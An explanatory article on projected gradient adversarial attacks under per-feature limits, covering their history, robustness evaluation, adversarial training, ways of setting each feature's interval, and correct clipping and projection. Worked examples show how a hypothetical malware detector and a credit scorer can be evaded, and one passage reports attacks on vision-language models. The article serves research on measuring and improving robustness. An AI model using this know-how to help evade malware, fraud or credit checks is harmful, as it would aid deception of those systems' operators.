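# Projected gradient attacks with a separate limit on each input feature

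## What projected gradient ascent does to an input

Projected gradient ascent is a method for finding small changes to an input that make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most of the literature calls it projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from an ordinary input, such as a photograph that the model classifies correctly, and moves it a short way in a direction that increases the model's error. It then pushes the result back into a region of allowed inputs and repeats. Researchers use it to measure how easily a model fails under deliberate interference, and to train models that fail less easily. The allowed region can have many shapes, and one of the simplest sets a separate lower and upper limit on every number in the input.

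### The model, its loss and the gradient

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns a label. The input is a list of numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), called features. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features, one brightness value per pixel. A program that detects malicious PDF files might use counts of the keywords in each file. Most classifiers compute a score or probability for every label and return the label with the highest value.

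The loss, L(f(x), y), measures how badly the model does on an input x whose correct label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to y. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss over many examples, while an attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input to raise the loss.

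Projected gradient ascent uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which is a list of n derivatives, one per feature. Each derivative is the rate at which the loss changes as that feature increases and the others stay fixed. A positive derivative means that raising the feature raises the loss. Backpropagation, which computes gradients for training, can also compute this gradient for all the features in a single pass.

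An adversarial example is an input altered within stated limits so that a model gets it wrong. The difference between the altered input and the original is the perturbation, written δ. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example". Its experiments on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, show that a model's accuracy under random noise is a poor guide to its accuracy under adversarial perturbations. Random noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, but adversarial perturbations about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero.

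Small changes to an input can have a large effect on a model's output partly because they add up across features. In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the features. If an attacker shifts each of n features by a small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score rises by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. This increase grows with n even though no feature moves by more than ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen in them.

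### The problem and the loop

Stated formally, the attacker wants to

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to x + δ ∈ S,

where S is the feasible region, the set of altered inputs that the attack is allowed to produce. Without S the problem would be trivial, since an attacker could swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog. A region that is too generous has the same defect. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that if every pixel runs from 0 to 1 and may move by more than 0.5, the attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey one, and no classifier can be expected to cope with that.

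Most work builds S from a single number, the budget ε, which sets how far the input may move. What "far" means depends on the choice of distance:

- The ℓ∞ ball contains every input in which no feature has moved by more than ε.
- The ℓ2 ball contains every input whose straight-line distance from the original, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is at most ε.
- The ℓ1 ball contains every input for which the absolute changes add up to at most ε.

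The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around an input x is a cube. The largest |δᵢ| is at most ε exactly when every |δᵢ| is, so each perturbed feature xᵢ + δᵢ can take any value from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, regardless of the other features. Giving each feature i its own limit εᵢ turns the cube into a box whose sides can differ in length. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls do not split into separate intervals like this, because a large change to one feature leaves less room for changes to the others.

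The loop itself is short:

```
given: input x, correct label y, feasible region S,
       step size α, number of steps T

x' ← x, or a random point of S
repeat T times:
    g  ← gradient of L(f(x'), y) with respect to x'
    x' ← x' + α · (a direction computed from g)
    x' ← the point of S nearest to x'
    optionally, stop if f now misclassifies x'
return x'
```

The projection step replaces x' with the nearest point of S. When S is a box, this step clips x' by setting any feature that has passed a limit back to that limit.

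An example with two features shows how the loop works. A hypothetical malware detector computes the score s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.3 and labels a file malicious when s is positive. A malicious file starts at (0.5, 0.5), where s = 0.8, so the detector catches it. The attack can move the first feature within [0.4, 0.6] and the second within [0.2, 0.8]. The cross-entropy loss for this file is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), and its gradient at the starting point is about (−0.93, 0.62), so the attack should lower the first feature and raise the second. With steps of 0.1 that use only the signs of the gradient, the run goes as follows.

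| Step | Before projection | After projection | Score s | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.8 | 0.37 |
| 1 | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| 2 | (0.3, 0.7) | (0.4, 0.7) | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.8) | −0.1 | 0.74 |

From the second step on, the first feature stays at its lower limit, and only changes to the second feature lower the score. After the third step the score is negative and the detector passes the file. With limits of ±0.1 on both features, the lowest possible score would have been 0.3, so no attack within those limits could have succeeded.

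Unlike this detector's loss, which is a simple slope, a real network's loss has many local peaks, and the loop may stop on a low one. The loop may also raise the loss without changing the label. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) state in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that none of the methods they describe guarantees a misclassification.

The method is usually called projected gradient descent because optimisation is conventionally written as minimisation, and climbing L is the same as descending −L. Mądry and colleagues describe the procedure as descent on −L.

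### Where the method came from

The step-and-project loop predates its popularity in image recognition. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013, describes it in full. The attack takes a step of fixed length along the gradient and, if the result is too far from the original, projects it onto the boundary of the feasible region. This version used gradient descent, since it lowered the score by which the classifier recognised malicious files.

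Biggio and colleagues ran their main test on PDF malware, using keyword counts as features, with a separate limit on each. Adding an object to a PDF is easy, but removing one can corrupt the file, so each count could only rise from its original value, to a maximum of 100. An ℓ1 budget also capped the total number of added keywords. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear classifier. The attack raised the count of the keyword with the largest weight to its limit, then moved on to the next. Neural networks seemed much more robust, but Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions where the gradient is close to zero and the attack makes little progress. The attack succeeded far more often when they added a term that pulled the file towards known legitimate ones, which showed that much of the apparent robustness had come from the search failing.

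In the same year, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation r that would make a network return a chosen wrong label l. They could not solve this exactly, so they minimised c|r| + loss(x + r, l) with every pixel kept between 0 and 1, and searched for a suitable constant c. They used box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from successive gradients. The box is only the range of valid pixel values. The first term penalises larger perturbations but sets no limit on their size. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) restates the same objective with squared ℓ2 distance as the penalty.

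L-BFGS found adversarial examples reliably but slowly. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues cut the cost to one gradient:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

Every feature with a non-zero derivative moves by its full budget, up if the derivative is positive and down if it is negative. This increases the loss as much as possible if the loss is linear across the box. On MNIST, with pixels between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, this single step made a simple linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of the test images and a stronger neural network misclassify 89.4%.

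Kurakin and colleagues then repeated the same step many times at a smaller size, clipping the image after each step to keep it within ε of the original. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, they moved each pixel by 1 per step. They compared the variants on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The one-step method halved the accuracy of the Inception v3 classifier even at the smallest values of ε, but increasing ε had little further effect until it passed 32, by which point the noise mostly obscured the picture. The iterated version was more effective at fooling the classifier for ε below 48, and its finer perturbations left the image recognisable.

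What Mądry and colleagues added in 2017 was mainly a way of seeing all this. They identified the iterated sign method with projected gradient descent, a standard tool for optimisation under constraints, and made it the inner half of a larger problem:

minimise over θ the average, over examples (x, y), of max L(θ, x + δ, y),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and the maximum runs over all allowed perturbations δ. The attacker solves the inside and the trainer solves the outside. They also started the attack from random points in the box. With 100,000 such starts on a single image, the runs ended at many different peaks, but the peaks had very similar heights. On that evidence they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better than PGD.

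### Measuring robustness and training for it

The loop uses the gradient, so whoever runs it needs the model's architecture and parameters. Researchers call this white-box access; Biggio and colleagues called it perfect knowledge. An attacker without this access can sometimes succeed by training a substitute model and attacking that. In the PDF experiments, attacks on a substitute trained on 100 files that the target had labelled evaded the target almost as often as attacks with full access. Someone testing their own model already has white-box access, and using it gives the more demanding test.

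The usual result of such a test is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. For example, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) describes PGD as a standard tool for evaluating robustness and runs it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Each attack takes 20 sign steps, each a quarter of the budget, with projection onto the ℓ∞ ball and clipping to the valid range of 0 to 1. The test repeats this from three random starts and keeps the worst outcome for each image. Because an attack may miss adversarial examples that exist, measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure. A weak attack therefore makes a model look more robust than it is.

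In adversarial training, the trainer runs the attack against the current model for each batch of examples, then updates the parameters on the altered inputs with their original labels. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth losses, since the gradient at the worst perturbation is then a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly, and the attack finds only an approximate worst case, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss fell steadily in practice. With seven attack steps per batch, each parameter update requires seven extra gradient computations.

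Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained a network on an equal mix of clean examples and adversarial examples from their one-step attack, and its error on such adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later showed that, at large budgets, a network trained against the single step learns to resist that step but has no robustness to PGD. They trained their own network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, against seven-step PGD with a budget of 8 on the 255-point scale. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under the one-step attack and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, so testing it with the single step alone would have overstated its robustness by ten points.

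The attack has changed very little since then, although the models have changed a great deal. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) ran it on two vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in text. The attack altered only the picture, by at most ε in each pixel channel, to raise the model's own loss on its text output. On 500 questions, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-13B fell from 87.4% to 79.0% at ε = 8/255. Llama 3.2 Vision fell from 42.8% to 33.0%, but Meta reports 75.2% for that model on clean images. Fox and colleagues attribute most of that gap to their own set-up, so the Llama figures are weak evidence either way. The largest limit they tried, 255/255, allows every possible image, including a blank one, yet LLaVA still scored 51.4%. Perhaps the model can answer half of these questions without seeing the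 picture, helped by a scoring rule that accepts partial matches, or perhaps the attack stopped well short of the worst image.

The loop also works on networks whose output is not a label or a sentence. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (Sun, 2026) applies it to networks that replace slow numerical solvers of differential equations, such as those that predict how a fluid will flow from its initial state. The correct answer changes with the input, so the loss compares the network F with the solver G at the altered input, ‖F(x + δ) − G(x + δ)‖. In one fluid-flow example, the attack raised this discrepancy from 34.82 to 263.9. At the smallest budget in the fluid-flow tests, attacks that tracked the changing answer reached an average discrepancy of 127, against 60 for attacks that held the answer fixed at its original value. Sun also used the attack for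 training, which on a simpler equation cut the loss increase an attack could cause to about a third of its former level. Most of these experiments limit the ℓ2 size of the perturbation, so the feasible region is a ball and the features share one budget.

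## Setting the allowed interval for each feature

A box needs two numbers for each feature: the lowest and the highest value that the attack may give it. These depend on which values are valid for the feature and on how far the attacker can move it. If feature i can only take values from aᵢ to bᵢ, and its budget is εᵢ, the limits are

lower limit lᵢ = max(aᵢ, xᵢ − εᵢ),

upper limit uᵢ = min(bᵢ, xᵢ + εᵢ).

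In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2019) write the limits for images this way, with a = 0, b = 1 and the same ε for every pixel. If ε = 0.1, a pixel with brightness 0.95 can take any value from 0.85 to 1, so the original value need not be in the middle of its interval.

An attack that ignores aᵢ and bᵢ can produce meaningless feature values. Neural networks usually receive a categorical feature as a group of numbers, one per category, with 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the others. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) describes running an attack designed for images on such data without constraints. Some of the numbers that should have been 0 or 1 reached 247,739. Limits of 0 and 1 would have prevented this, but ensuring that exactly one number in the group equals 1 requires a constraint that links features.

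Evaluators often set aᵢ and bᵢ to the smallest and largest values in the training data, but a new input may fall outside that range. If the largest income in the data is 500 and a new applicant earns 600, a budget of 50 gives a lower limit of 550 and an upper limit of 500, so no value satisfies both. The evaluator then has to widen the domain before running the attack.

### Fixed features and one-way features

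A feature that the attacker cannot change gets a budget of zero, so both of its limits equal xᵢ. If a feature is easier to move one way than the other, the formula needs separate budgets for decreases and increases. Setting the budget for decreases to zero gives the interval [xᵢ, uᵢ], which Biggio and colleagues used for keyword counts in PDF files.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, give several reasons for unequal limits. Malware authors can easily add libraries that a program does not need, but removing the ones it uses may break it. Stripping a digital signature from a file is far easier than obtaining one from Microsoft. A website that secretly mines cryptocurrency on its visitors' computers cannot drop the function that does the mining. Some changes would also attract attention, such as sending more tweets than 99% of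 users.

Chen and colleagues turn such judgements into numbers by rating the cost of raising and of lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. Each rating allows a change of up to a set percentage of the feature's maximum value, with smaller percentages for higher costs. The limits can also depend on the input. In one of their examples, a feature cannot change if the input is benign. If the input is malicious, the feature can only increase when the input scores above 0.9, and otherwise can move by up to 10% of its own value in either direction.

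Chen and colleagues used the intervals in training rather than in PGD because their classifiers are ensembles of decision trees, whose output changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. In a test on spam links on Twitter, evading their best model cost 10.6 times as much as evading a model with ordinary training. Wider intervals generally lowered accuracy and did not always increase robustness, so Chen and colleagues recommend tuning the widths like any other training setting.

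### A credit-scoring example

A hypothetical lender scores loan applicants with

s = 0.02·income − 0.10·accounts − 4·debt + 0.01·age − 0.2

and approves those who score above 0. Income is in thousands of dollars a year, accounts is the number of open credit accounts, debt is the share of income that goes on repayments, and age is in years. An applicant with the values (40, 6, 0.50, 30) scores 0.8 − 0.6 − 2.0 + 0.3 − 0.2 = −1.7, and the lender refuses the loan.

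The range Rᵢ of a feature is the width of its domain, bᵢ − aᵢ. The intervals below use a budget of 10% of the range for each of the first three features and keep age fixed.

| Feature | Original value | Domain | Budget | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 0 to 500 | 50 | [0, 90] |
| Accounts | 6 | 0 to 40 | 4 | [2, 10] |
| Debt | 0.50 | 0 to 1 | 0.1 | [0.4, 0.6] |
| Age | 30 | – | 0 | [30, 30] |

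Only income's interval would extend outside its domain, because 40 − 50 is negative. The highest score in this box is 0.1, at (90, 2, 0.4, 30), so an approval is barely possible.

### Converting the limits for standardised inputs

Many models do not receive features in their original units. A common preparation step is standardisation, which replaces xᵢ with (xᵢ − mᵢ)/dᵢ, where mᵢ is the feature's mean in the training data and dᵢ its standard deviation. An attack on the standardised inputs needs limits on the same scale:

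[(lᵢ − mᵢ)/dᵢ, (uᵢ − mᵢ)/dᵢ].

If each feature is standardized by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation dᵢ, the budget εᵢ becomes εᵢ/dᵢ. For example, if the lender's training data have a mean income of 60 and a standard deviation of 50, the applicant's income of 40 becomes −0.4 and the interval [0, 90] becomes [−1.2, 0.6]. Code written for images might clip every input to between 0 and 1. Here that would change the applicant's standardized income from −0.4 to 0, which raises the income to the mean of 60 before the attack's first step.

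Standardising the inputs does not make one budget suitable for all of them. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021) note in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* that standardising gives every feature the same standard deviation but not the same range. For example, a budget of one standard deviation could cover 10% of the range of income but 20% of the range of debt.

With a non-linear transformation such as a logarithm, the evaluator has to convert the lower and upper limits separately, because no single scaling factor converts the budget. An interval that is symmetric in dollars becomes asymmetric on a logarithmic scale.

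### One budget for all features, or a share of each range

A single ε makes sense for pixels, which all have the same unit and range, but not for the features in the credit example. With ε = 0.1, debt can vary over its whole interval in the table, but income can rise only from 40 to 40.1. Raising ε to 4 lets accounts vary over its interval in the table, but it also lets debt take any value.

Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, met the same problem when they ran ordinary PGD on tabular data for comparison. They set ε to 100 for every feature, which puts no restriction on a feature whose range is narrower than that. Their own attack measures each change as a fraction of the feature's range. The condition max |δᵢ|/Rᵢ ≤ ε gives each feature the interval

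[xᵢ − εRᵢ, xᵢ + εRᵢ],

and the attack also keeps each feature within its valid domain. In most of their experiments, on data about phishing websites, bank customers and personal incomes, ε was 1/30. The rule covers only features with a natural order. A distance between two categories, such as two occupations, has no clear meaning, so categorical features need separate treatment.

A share of the range is easy to compute and needs no expert knowledge, but the range depends on the most extreme values in the data. If one person in the lender's data earned 5,000, the budget for income would be 500, more than twelve times what this applicant earns. Even with the budget of 50 in the table, the applicant's income could more than double.

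Small shares can also accidentally prevent a feature from changing at all. With ε = 1/30, a count that runs from 0 to 20 can change by at most about 0.67, so its interval contains no whole number other than the original. Both problems are easy to spot when the intervals are converted back to their original units.

### Limits from local variation in an image

Even among pixels, equal limits may not suit the attacker's purpose. Croce and Hein wanted changes that people would not notice. They argue that a single ε would have to be very small, because people notice slight variations in smooth areas such as sky. They therefore allow larger changes to pixels where the image already varies.

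For a greyscale image, they take the standard deviation of the brightness of a pixel and its two horizontal neighbours, and do the same vertically. The square root of the smaller result is σᵢ, and the limits are

lᵢ = max(0, xᵢ − κσᵢ), uᵢ = min(1, xᵢ + κσᵢ),

where κ sets the overall size of the changes. If the smaller standard deviation is 0.09, then σᵢ is 0.3, and with κ = 0.8 the pixel can move by 0.24 either way. Using the smaller of the two directions protects straight edges. Brightness does not vary along a clean vertical edge, so σᵢ is zero for the pixels on it and they cannot change. The square root gives proportionally more room to pixels with little variation around them.

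In a colour image, the red, green and blue values of pixel i share one multiplier λᵢ between −κ and κ, and the new value of channel j is (1 + λᵢσᵢⱼ)xᵢⱼ. The pixel can therefore move only along a line, so the allowed region is not a true box. Moving along this line mostly changes the pixel's intensity and leaves its colour much the same.

Croce and Hein combined these limits with a cap on the number of pixels that could change, and measured robust accuracy on 500 images. On an ordinary MNIST network, PGD that could set any 15 pixels to any brightness reduced accuracy to 3.6%. With the local limits, PGD could change 50 pixels but reduced accuracy only to 49.2%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 7.0% with 10 unrestricted pixels and 27.6% with 100 restricted ones. Much of the unrestricted attack's strength evidently came from large changes to individual pixels.

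The limits did not always hide the changes. PGD's changes were more visible than those from a random search under the same limits. Croce and Hein suggest that PGD sometimes moved neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, which creates contrast even though each pixel stays within its own interval. Lowering κ made the changes harder to see but reduced the success rate.

### Limits from the attacker's costs

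A fraudster may care less about whether a change is noticeable than about what it costs. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, set the budget in money. For their card-fraud data, they assume an attacker pays $0.10 to disguise the type of device, $0.20 for a new email address and about $20, the darknet market price, for a different type of payment card. For their home-loan data, they assume a new SIM card costs $10 and a temporary change to official records, such as transferring ownership of a car, costs $100.

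For a numeric feature j, let cⱼ⁺ be the cost of raising it by one unit and cⱼ⁻ the cost of lowering it by one unit. An attacker who spent the whole budget ε on this feature could reach any point in

[xⱼ − ε/cⱼ⁻, xⱼ + ε/cⱼ⁺].

Together these intervals form a box that includes changes the attacker can't afford. If all n features are at their limits, the attacker has spent n times the budget. The affordable changes form a weighted ℓ1 ball, because money spent on one feature is no longer available for the rest. Kireev and colleagues criticise per-feature limits for this reason, but grant that the problem is simpler to solve when features are independent. Limiting spending to ε/n per feature makes every point in the box affordable, but excludes an attacker who spends the whole budget on one feature.

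The generous box is still useful because a model that withstands every point in it also withstands every attack within the attacker's budget. If the model fails at some point in the box, the evaluator has to check that the combined changes fit that budget before concluding that a real attacker could cause the same failure.

In the card-fraud experiments, a budget of $10 covered a new device type and a new email address, and $30 also covered the card. Raising the budget from $10 to $30 increased the attack's success rate from 45.3% to 56.6%, averaged over three kinds of model. The attack was a greedy search rather than PGD, and it repeatedly made the single change that moved the model's score furthest per dollar. Against TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, it succeeded more often and at lower cost than a version of PGD adapted to the weighted ℓ1 ball. PGD moves through continuous values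 and must then convert the result into actual categories, which may explain part of the gap.

Kireev and colleagues also let the budget vary between inputs. They set it to the attacker's gain minus a minimum profit, because a fraudster can afford to spend more on disguising a $2,000 transaction than a $200 one. On the home-loan data, adversarial training with one budget for every application gave little protection against profit-seeking attackers and sometimes increased their profit. Training with budgets tied to the size of the loan reduced both the attackers' success rate and their profit.

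These results depend on costs that the researchers had to estimate, but the defender does not need exact figures. If the estimates are no higher than the attacker's true costs, a model that withstands an attacker with the estimated costs also withstands the real attacker.

Deciding which features the attacker can change may matter more than setting a price for changing each one. A model that ignores every changeable feature is immune to the attack. In a dataset for detecting Twitter bots, ignoring these features lowered accuracy only slightly, from 77.5% to 77.3%. In the home-loan data, it lowered accuracy from 68.0% to 55.6%, not far above the 50.1% of random guessing.

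### Limits from weights and correlations

Erdemir and colleagues put the budgets for all the features into one matrix, Ω, and require

‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε.

If Ω is diagonal and the norm is ℓ∞, every feature must satisfy |δᵢ| ≤ ε/Ωᵢᵢ, so the allowed region is a box. With the ℓ2 norm, the region is an ellipsoid, and feature i can move by ε/Ωᵢᵢ only if no other feature moves. Their main experiments use ℓ2, so they are evidence about unequal budgets in general and only indirectly about boxes.

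They tried four ways of choosing Ω:

- **Correlation with the label.** Ωᵢᵢ is proportional to 1/|ρᵢ|, where ρᵢ is the correlation between feature i and the correct label. Features that predict the label well get more room.
- **Shapley values.** These estimate how much each feature contributes to the model's output, and features that contribute more get more room.
- **A mask.** Only the features that an expert expects attackers to change can move.
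- **Covariance.** Ω is chosen so that ‖Ωδ‖₂ = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a change as small if real data often vary in that direction. If two features usually rise together, raising both uses less of the budget than raising one and lowering the other. Such a matrix is generally not diagonal, so it does not give separate intervals even under ℓ∞.

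Kireev and colleagues describe earlier attacks that make their larger changes to unimportant features, where a human checker is less likely to notice, instead of giving the widest intervals to the most predictive features. An attacker who wants to stay hidden may reasonably choose the opposite weights from a trainer who wants to protect the model's most useful features.

Erdemir and colleagues tested their weights as a defence. They trained networks with ℓ2 PGD, using either equal budgets or one of the four choices of Ω, and then measured how many adversarial examples from other researchers' attacks the networks detected. The data covered Windows and PDF malware, credit risk and Twitter spam. They adjusted ε for each choice of Ω so that the average ℓ2 size of the training perturbations was about the same. Otherwise, a choice of Ω could have looked better simply because it allowed larger perturbations.

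The table shows the percentage of adversarial examples caught when Σ is computed from the class the attacker wants to imitate, such as harmless files. For datasets tested at several perturbation sizes, it uses the size at which these weights gained most over equal budgets.

| Data | Average perturbation size | Ordinary training | Equal budgets | Covariance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | 6.7 | 73.0 | 86.3 | 89.0 |
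| PDF malware | 1 | 11.1 | 87.4 | 92.9 |
| Credit risk | 0.3 | 60.0 | 66.4 | 69.0 |
| Twitter spam | 0.3 | 17.5 | 58.3 | 67.9 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from adversarial training. The weights added less, and their advantage varied with the perturbation size. On the spam data, it was 9.6 points at a size of 0.3, but at 0.7 the covariance weights did slightly worse than equal budgets (89.1% against 89.6%). The credit result is based on 155 adversarial examples, so its gain of 2.6 points is about four applicants.

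Even when the average perturbation size is matched, individual perturbations can still be larger than equal budgets would allow. Erdemir and colleagues tested the effect of this on the spam data by training another network under both the weighted limit and the ordinary ℓ2 limit. Against a standard ℓ2 PGD attack with ε = 0.5, the network trained with equal budgets detected 30.5% of the adversarial examples, the one with covariance weights 61.8%, and the one with both limits 47.9%. All three had an average training perturbation of about 0.3. A little over half of the gain from covariance weights therefore remained when every training perturbation had to stay within the ordinary ℓ2 ball.

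The mask gave the largest gains on Windows malware. The attacks in that test padded files with extra bytes, which affected only three groups of features, and the mask confined the training perturbations to those groups. Training with the mask raised the detection rate for adversarial examples by 2.6 to 7.4 percentage points over training with equal budgets, depending on the perturbation size, while none of the statistical weights raised it by more than 2.7. The comparison favours the mask because Erdemir and colleagues designed it knowing which attacks it would be tested against. The mask is the simplest of the four to express as intervals because it gives every feature outside the chosen groups an interval of zero width.

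## Projecting back onto the feasible region

Projection is simple when each feature has its own interval, because clipping gives the nearest allowed point. Projection is harder when features share a budget, and a common shortcut prevents the attack from reaching part of the feasible region.

### The nearest point in a box

Let y be the point that the step has reached, and let lᵢ and uᵢ be the limits of feature i. The nearest point z in the box minimises

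(z₁ − y₁)² + (z₂ − y₂)² + … + (zₙ − yₙ)²

subject to lᵢ ≤ zᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every feature. Each term contains one feature and each limit applies to one feature, so the best value of z₁ does not depend on the others. The attack can therefore minimise each term separately:

- If yᵢ is between the limits, zᵢ = yᵢ makes the term zero.
- If yᵢ is above uᵢ, every allowed value is below yᵢ, and the closest is uᵢ.
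- If yᵢ is below lᵢ, the closest allowed value is lᵢ.

One formula covers all three cases:

zᵢ = max(lᵢ, min(yᵢ, uᵢ)).

The projection clips each feature to its interval. Croce and Hein use the same formula in their sparse attacks. In the credit-scoring example, clipping would change (100, 1, 0.45, 31) to (90, 2, 0.45, 30). Debt is already inside its interval, so it stays at 0.45 however far the other features overshoot.

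The proof also shows that the projection doesn't depend on the features' units. Measuring income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars multiplies its term in the squared distance by a million, but the same income still minimises that term. With a shared budget, changing one feature's units can change which point is nearest.

### Clipping to the budget and to the valid domain

Attack code often clips each feature twice, once to keep it within its budget and once to keep it within its valid domain. Both regions are boxes, and their overlap is the box from the previous section, with limits lᵢ and uᵢ.

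*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) proves that clipping to the two boxes in either order gives the nearest point in their overlap. If a value is too high, the two clips bring it down to the smaller of the two upper limits. Neither clip can push it below a lower limit, because the intervals overlap. The same argument applies to a value that is too low.

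The order of clipping matters if the intervals don't overlap. The applicant who earned 600 when the data stopped at 500 had a budget interval of [550, 650] and a domain of [0, 500]. Clipping to the budget first gives an income of 500, and clipping to the domain first gives 550. Neither satisfies both limits, and the code would return one of them without warning.

### Clipping the total change, at every step

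The budget limits the distance from the original input, so the attack has to clip the altered input itself. If it clips only each step, the total change can exceed the budget. For example, with a budget of 0.1, ten steps of 0.04 in the same direction move the feature by 0.4, even though each step is within the budget. Recentring the allowed interval on the current point after each step also lets the total change exceed the budget.

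This mistake is easy to copy from the literature. The formula for the iterated sign method in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* clips the step, although the text beside it correctly describes clipping the result. Since the steps are smaller than the budget, the clip in the formula has no effect.

Clipping only at the end can also make a successful attack fail. In the malware example from the first section, two sign steps without projection lead to (0.3, 0.7), where the score is −0.2 and the detector passes the file. An attack that stops at the first success would stop there. Clipping then moves the point to (0.4, 0.7), where the score is 0.1 and the detector flags the file again. One more step with projection would have succeeded.

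Addad, Kodjabachian and Meyer (2018), in *Clipping free attacks against artificial neural networks*, show a milder case. They altered a picture of a guitar so that a classifier would label it a potpie. Clipping the picture to a limit of 4 on the 255-point scale lowered the classifier's confidence in the wrong label from 95% to 88%, so the attack still worked on this single picture. With a shared budget, late clipping can weaken an attack far more, as experiments described below show.

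### Clipping and shrinking

Another way to return to the region is to shrink the whole perturbation until it fits. If δ = (3, 0.5) and each feature's limit is 1, clipping gives (1, 0.5), while shrinking divides both changes by 3 and gives (1, 0.17). Shrinking removes two thirds of the second feature's change, even though only the first feature exceeded its limit.

Shrinking is the true projection for the ℓ2 ball. Every point in a ball of radius ε is at least ‖δ‖ − ε away from a perturbation δ outside it, and the shrunken perturbation is exactly that far away. The other balls are not round, so shrinking usually doesn't give the nearest point. The table compares shrinking with projection for δ = (3, 0.5) and a budget of 1.

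| Region | Nearest point | After shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ ball (a box) | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.17) |
| ℓ2 ball | (0.99, 0.16) | (0.99, 0.16) |
| ℓ1 ball | (1, 0) | (0.86, 0.14) |

The shape of the feasible region affects the pattern of changes even when the gradient is the same. Projection onto a box leaves small changes alone, projection onto an ℓ2 ball scales all changes down by the same factor, and projection onto an ℓ1 ball can remove small changes entirely.

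Shrinking the whole perturbation to fit a box, instead of clipping each feature, can weaken an attack considerably. Suppose the loss is linear, with a slope of 1 for one feature and 0.1 for each of 1,000 others, and every feature can move by up to 1. With raw gradient steps and clipping, every feature eventually reaches its limit, and the loss rises by 1 + 1,000 × 0.1 = 101. With shrinking, the perturbation stays proportional to the gradient, so the first feature moves by 1 but the others move by only 0.1 each, and the loss rises by 1 + 1,000 × 0.01 = 11. With sign steps, both methods would give the same result here, because all the features move equally.

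Erdemir and colleagues use shrinking as the projection for every ℓp ball and for the weighted regions ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε. In their ℓ2 experiments, this is correct for the equal budgets but not for the unequal ones. For example, an ellipse might let one feature move by up to 1 and another by up to 3 when only one of them moves. For δ = (2, 3), the nearest point in the ellipse is about (0.61, 2.39), but shrinking gives (0.89, 1.34). The shrunken point is still inside the region, so the resulting adversarial example is valid, but it changes the feature with the larger limit by less than the nearest point does. Shrinking would be the true projection if distance were also measured in the weighted units, as ‖Ω(δ − δ′)‖₂.

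### A ball cut by a box

For images with an ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget, the feasible region is the intersection of a ball set by the budget and a box set by the valid pixel range. Projecting onto one and then the other does not always give the nearest point in this intersection.

Liang and colleagues prove this for the ℓ2 ball. Clipping to the box and projecting onto the ball lead to a point inside the region in either order, but clipping first usually comes much closer to the true projection. Suppose x = (0.9, 0.5), a step leads to (1.4, 0.8), and the ℓ2 budget is 0.5. Clipping to [0, 1] gives (1, 0.8), which is already inside the ball and is the nearest allowed point. Projecting onto the ball first gives (1.33, 0.76), and clipping then gives (1, 0.76). The second feature changes less in this order because the ball projection counts the first feature's full change of 0.5, although the box allows only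 0.1.

This problem is greatest for the ℓ1 ball because its usual budgets are large. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) uses an ℓ1 budget of 12 on CIFAR-10, compared with standard budgets of 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. Without the box constraint, a budget of 12 could move one pixel value by twelve times its full range. Two earlier PGD attacks, including SLIDE, projected onto the ball and then clipped.

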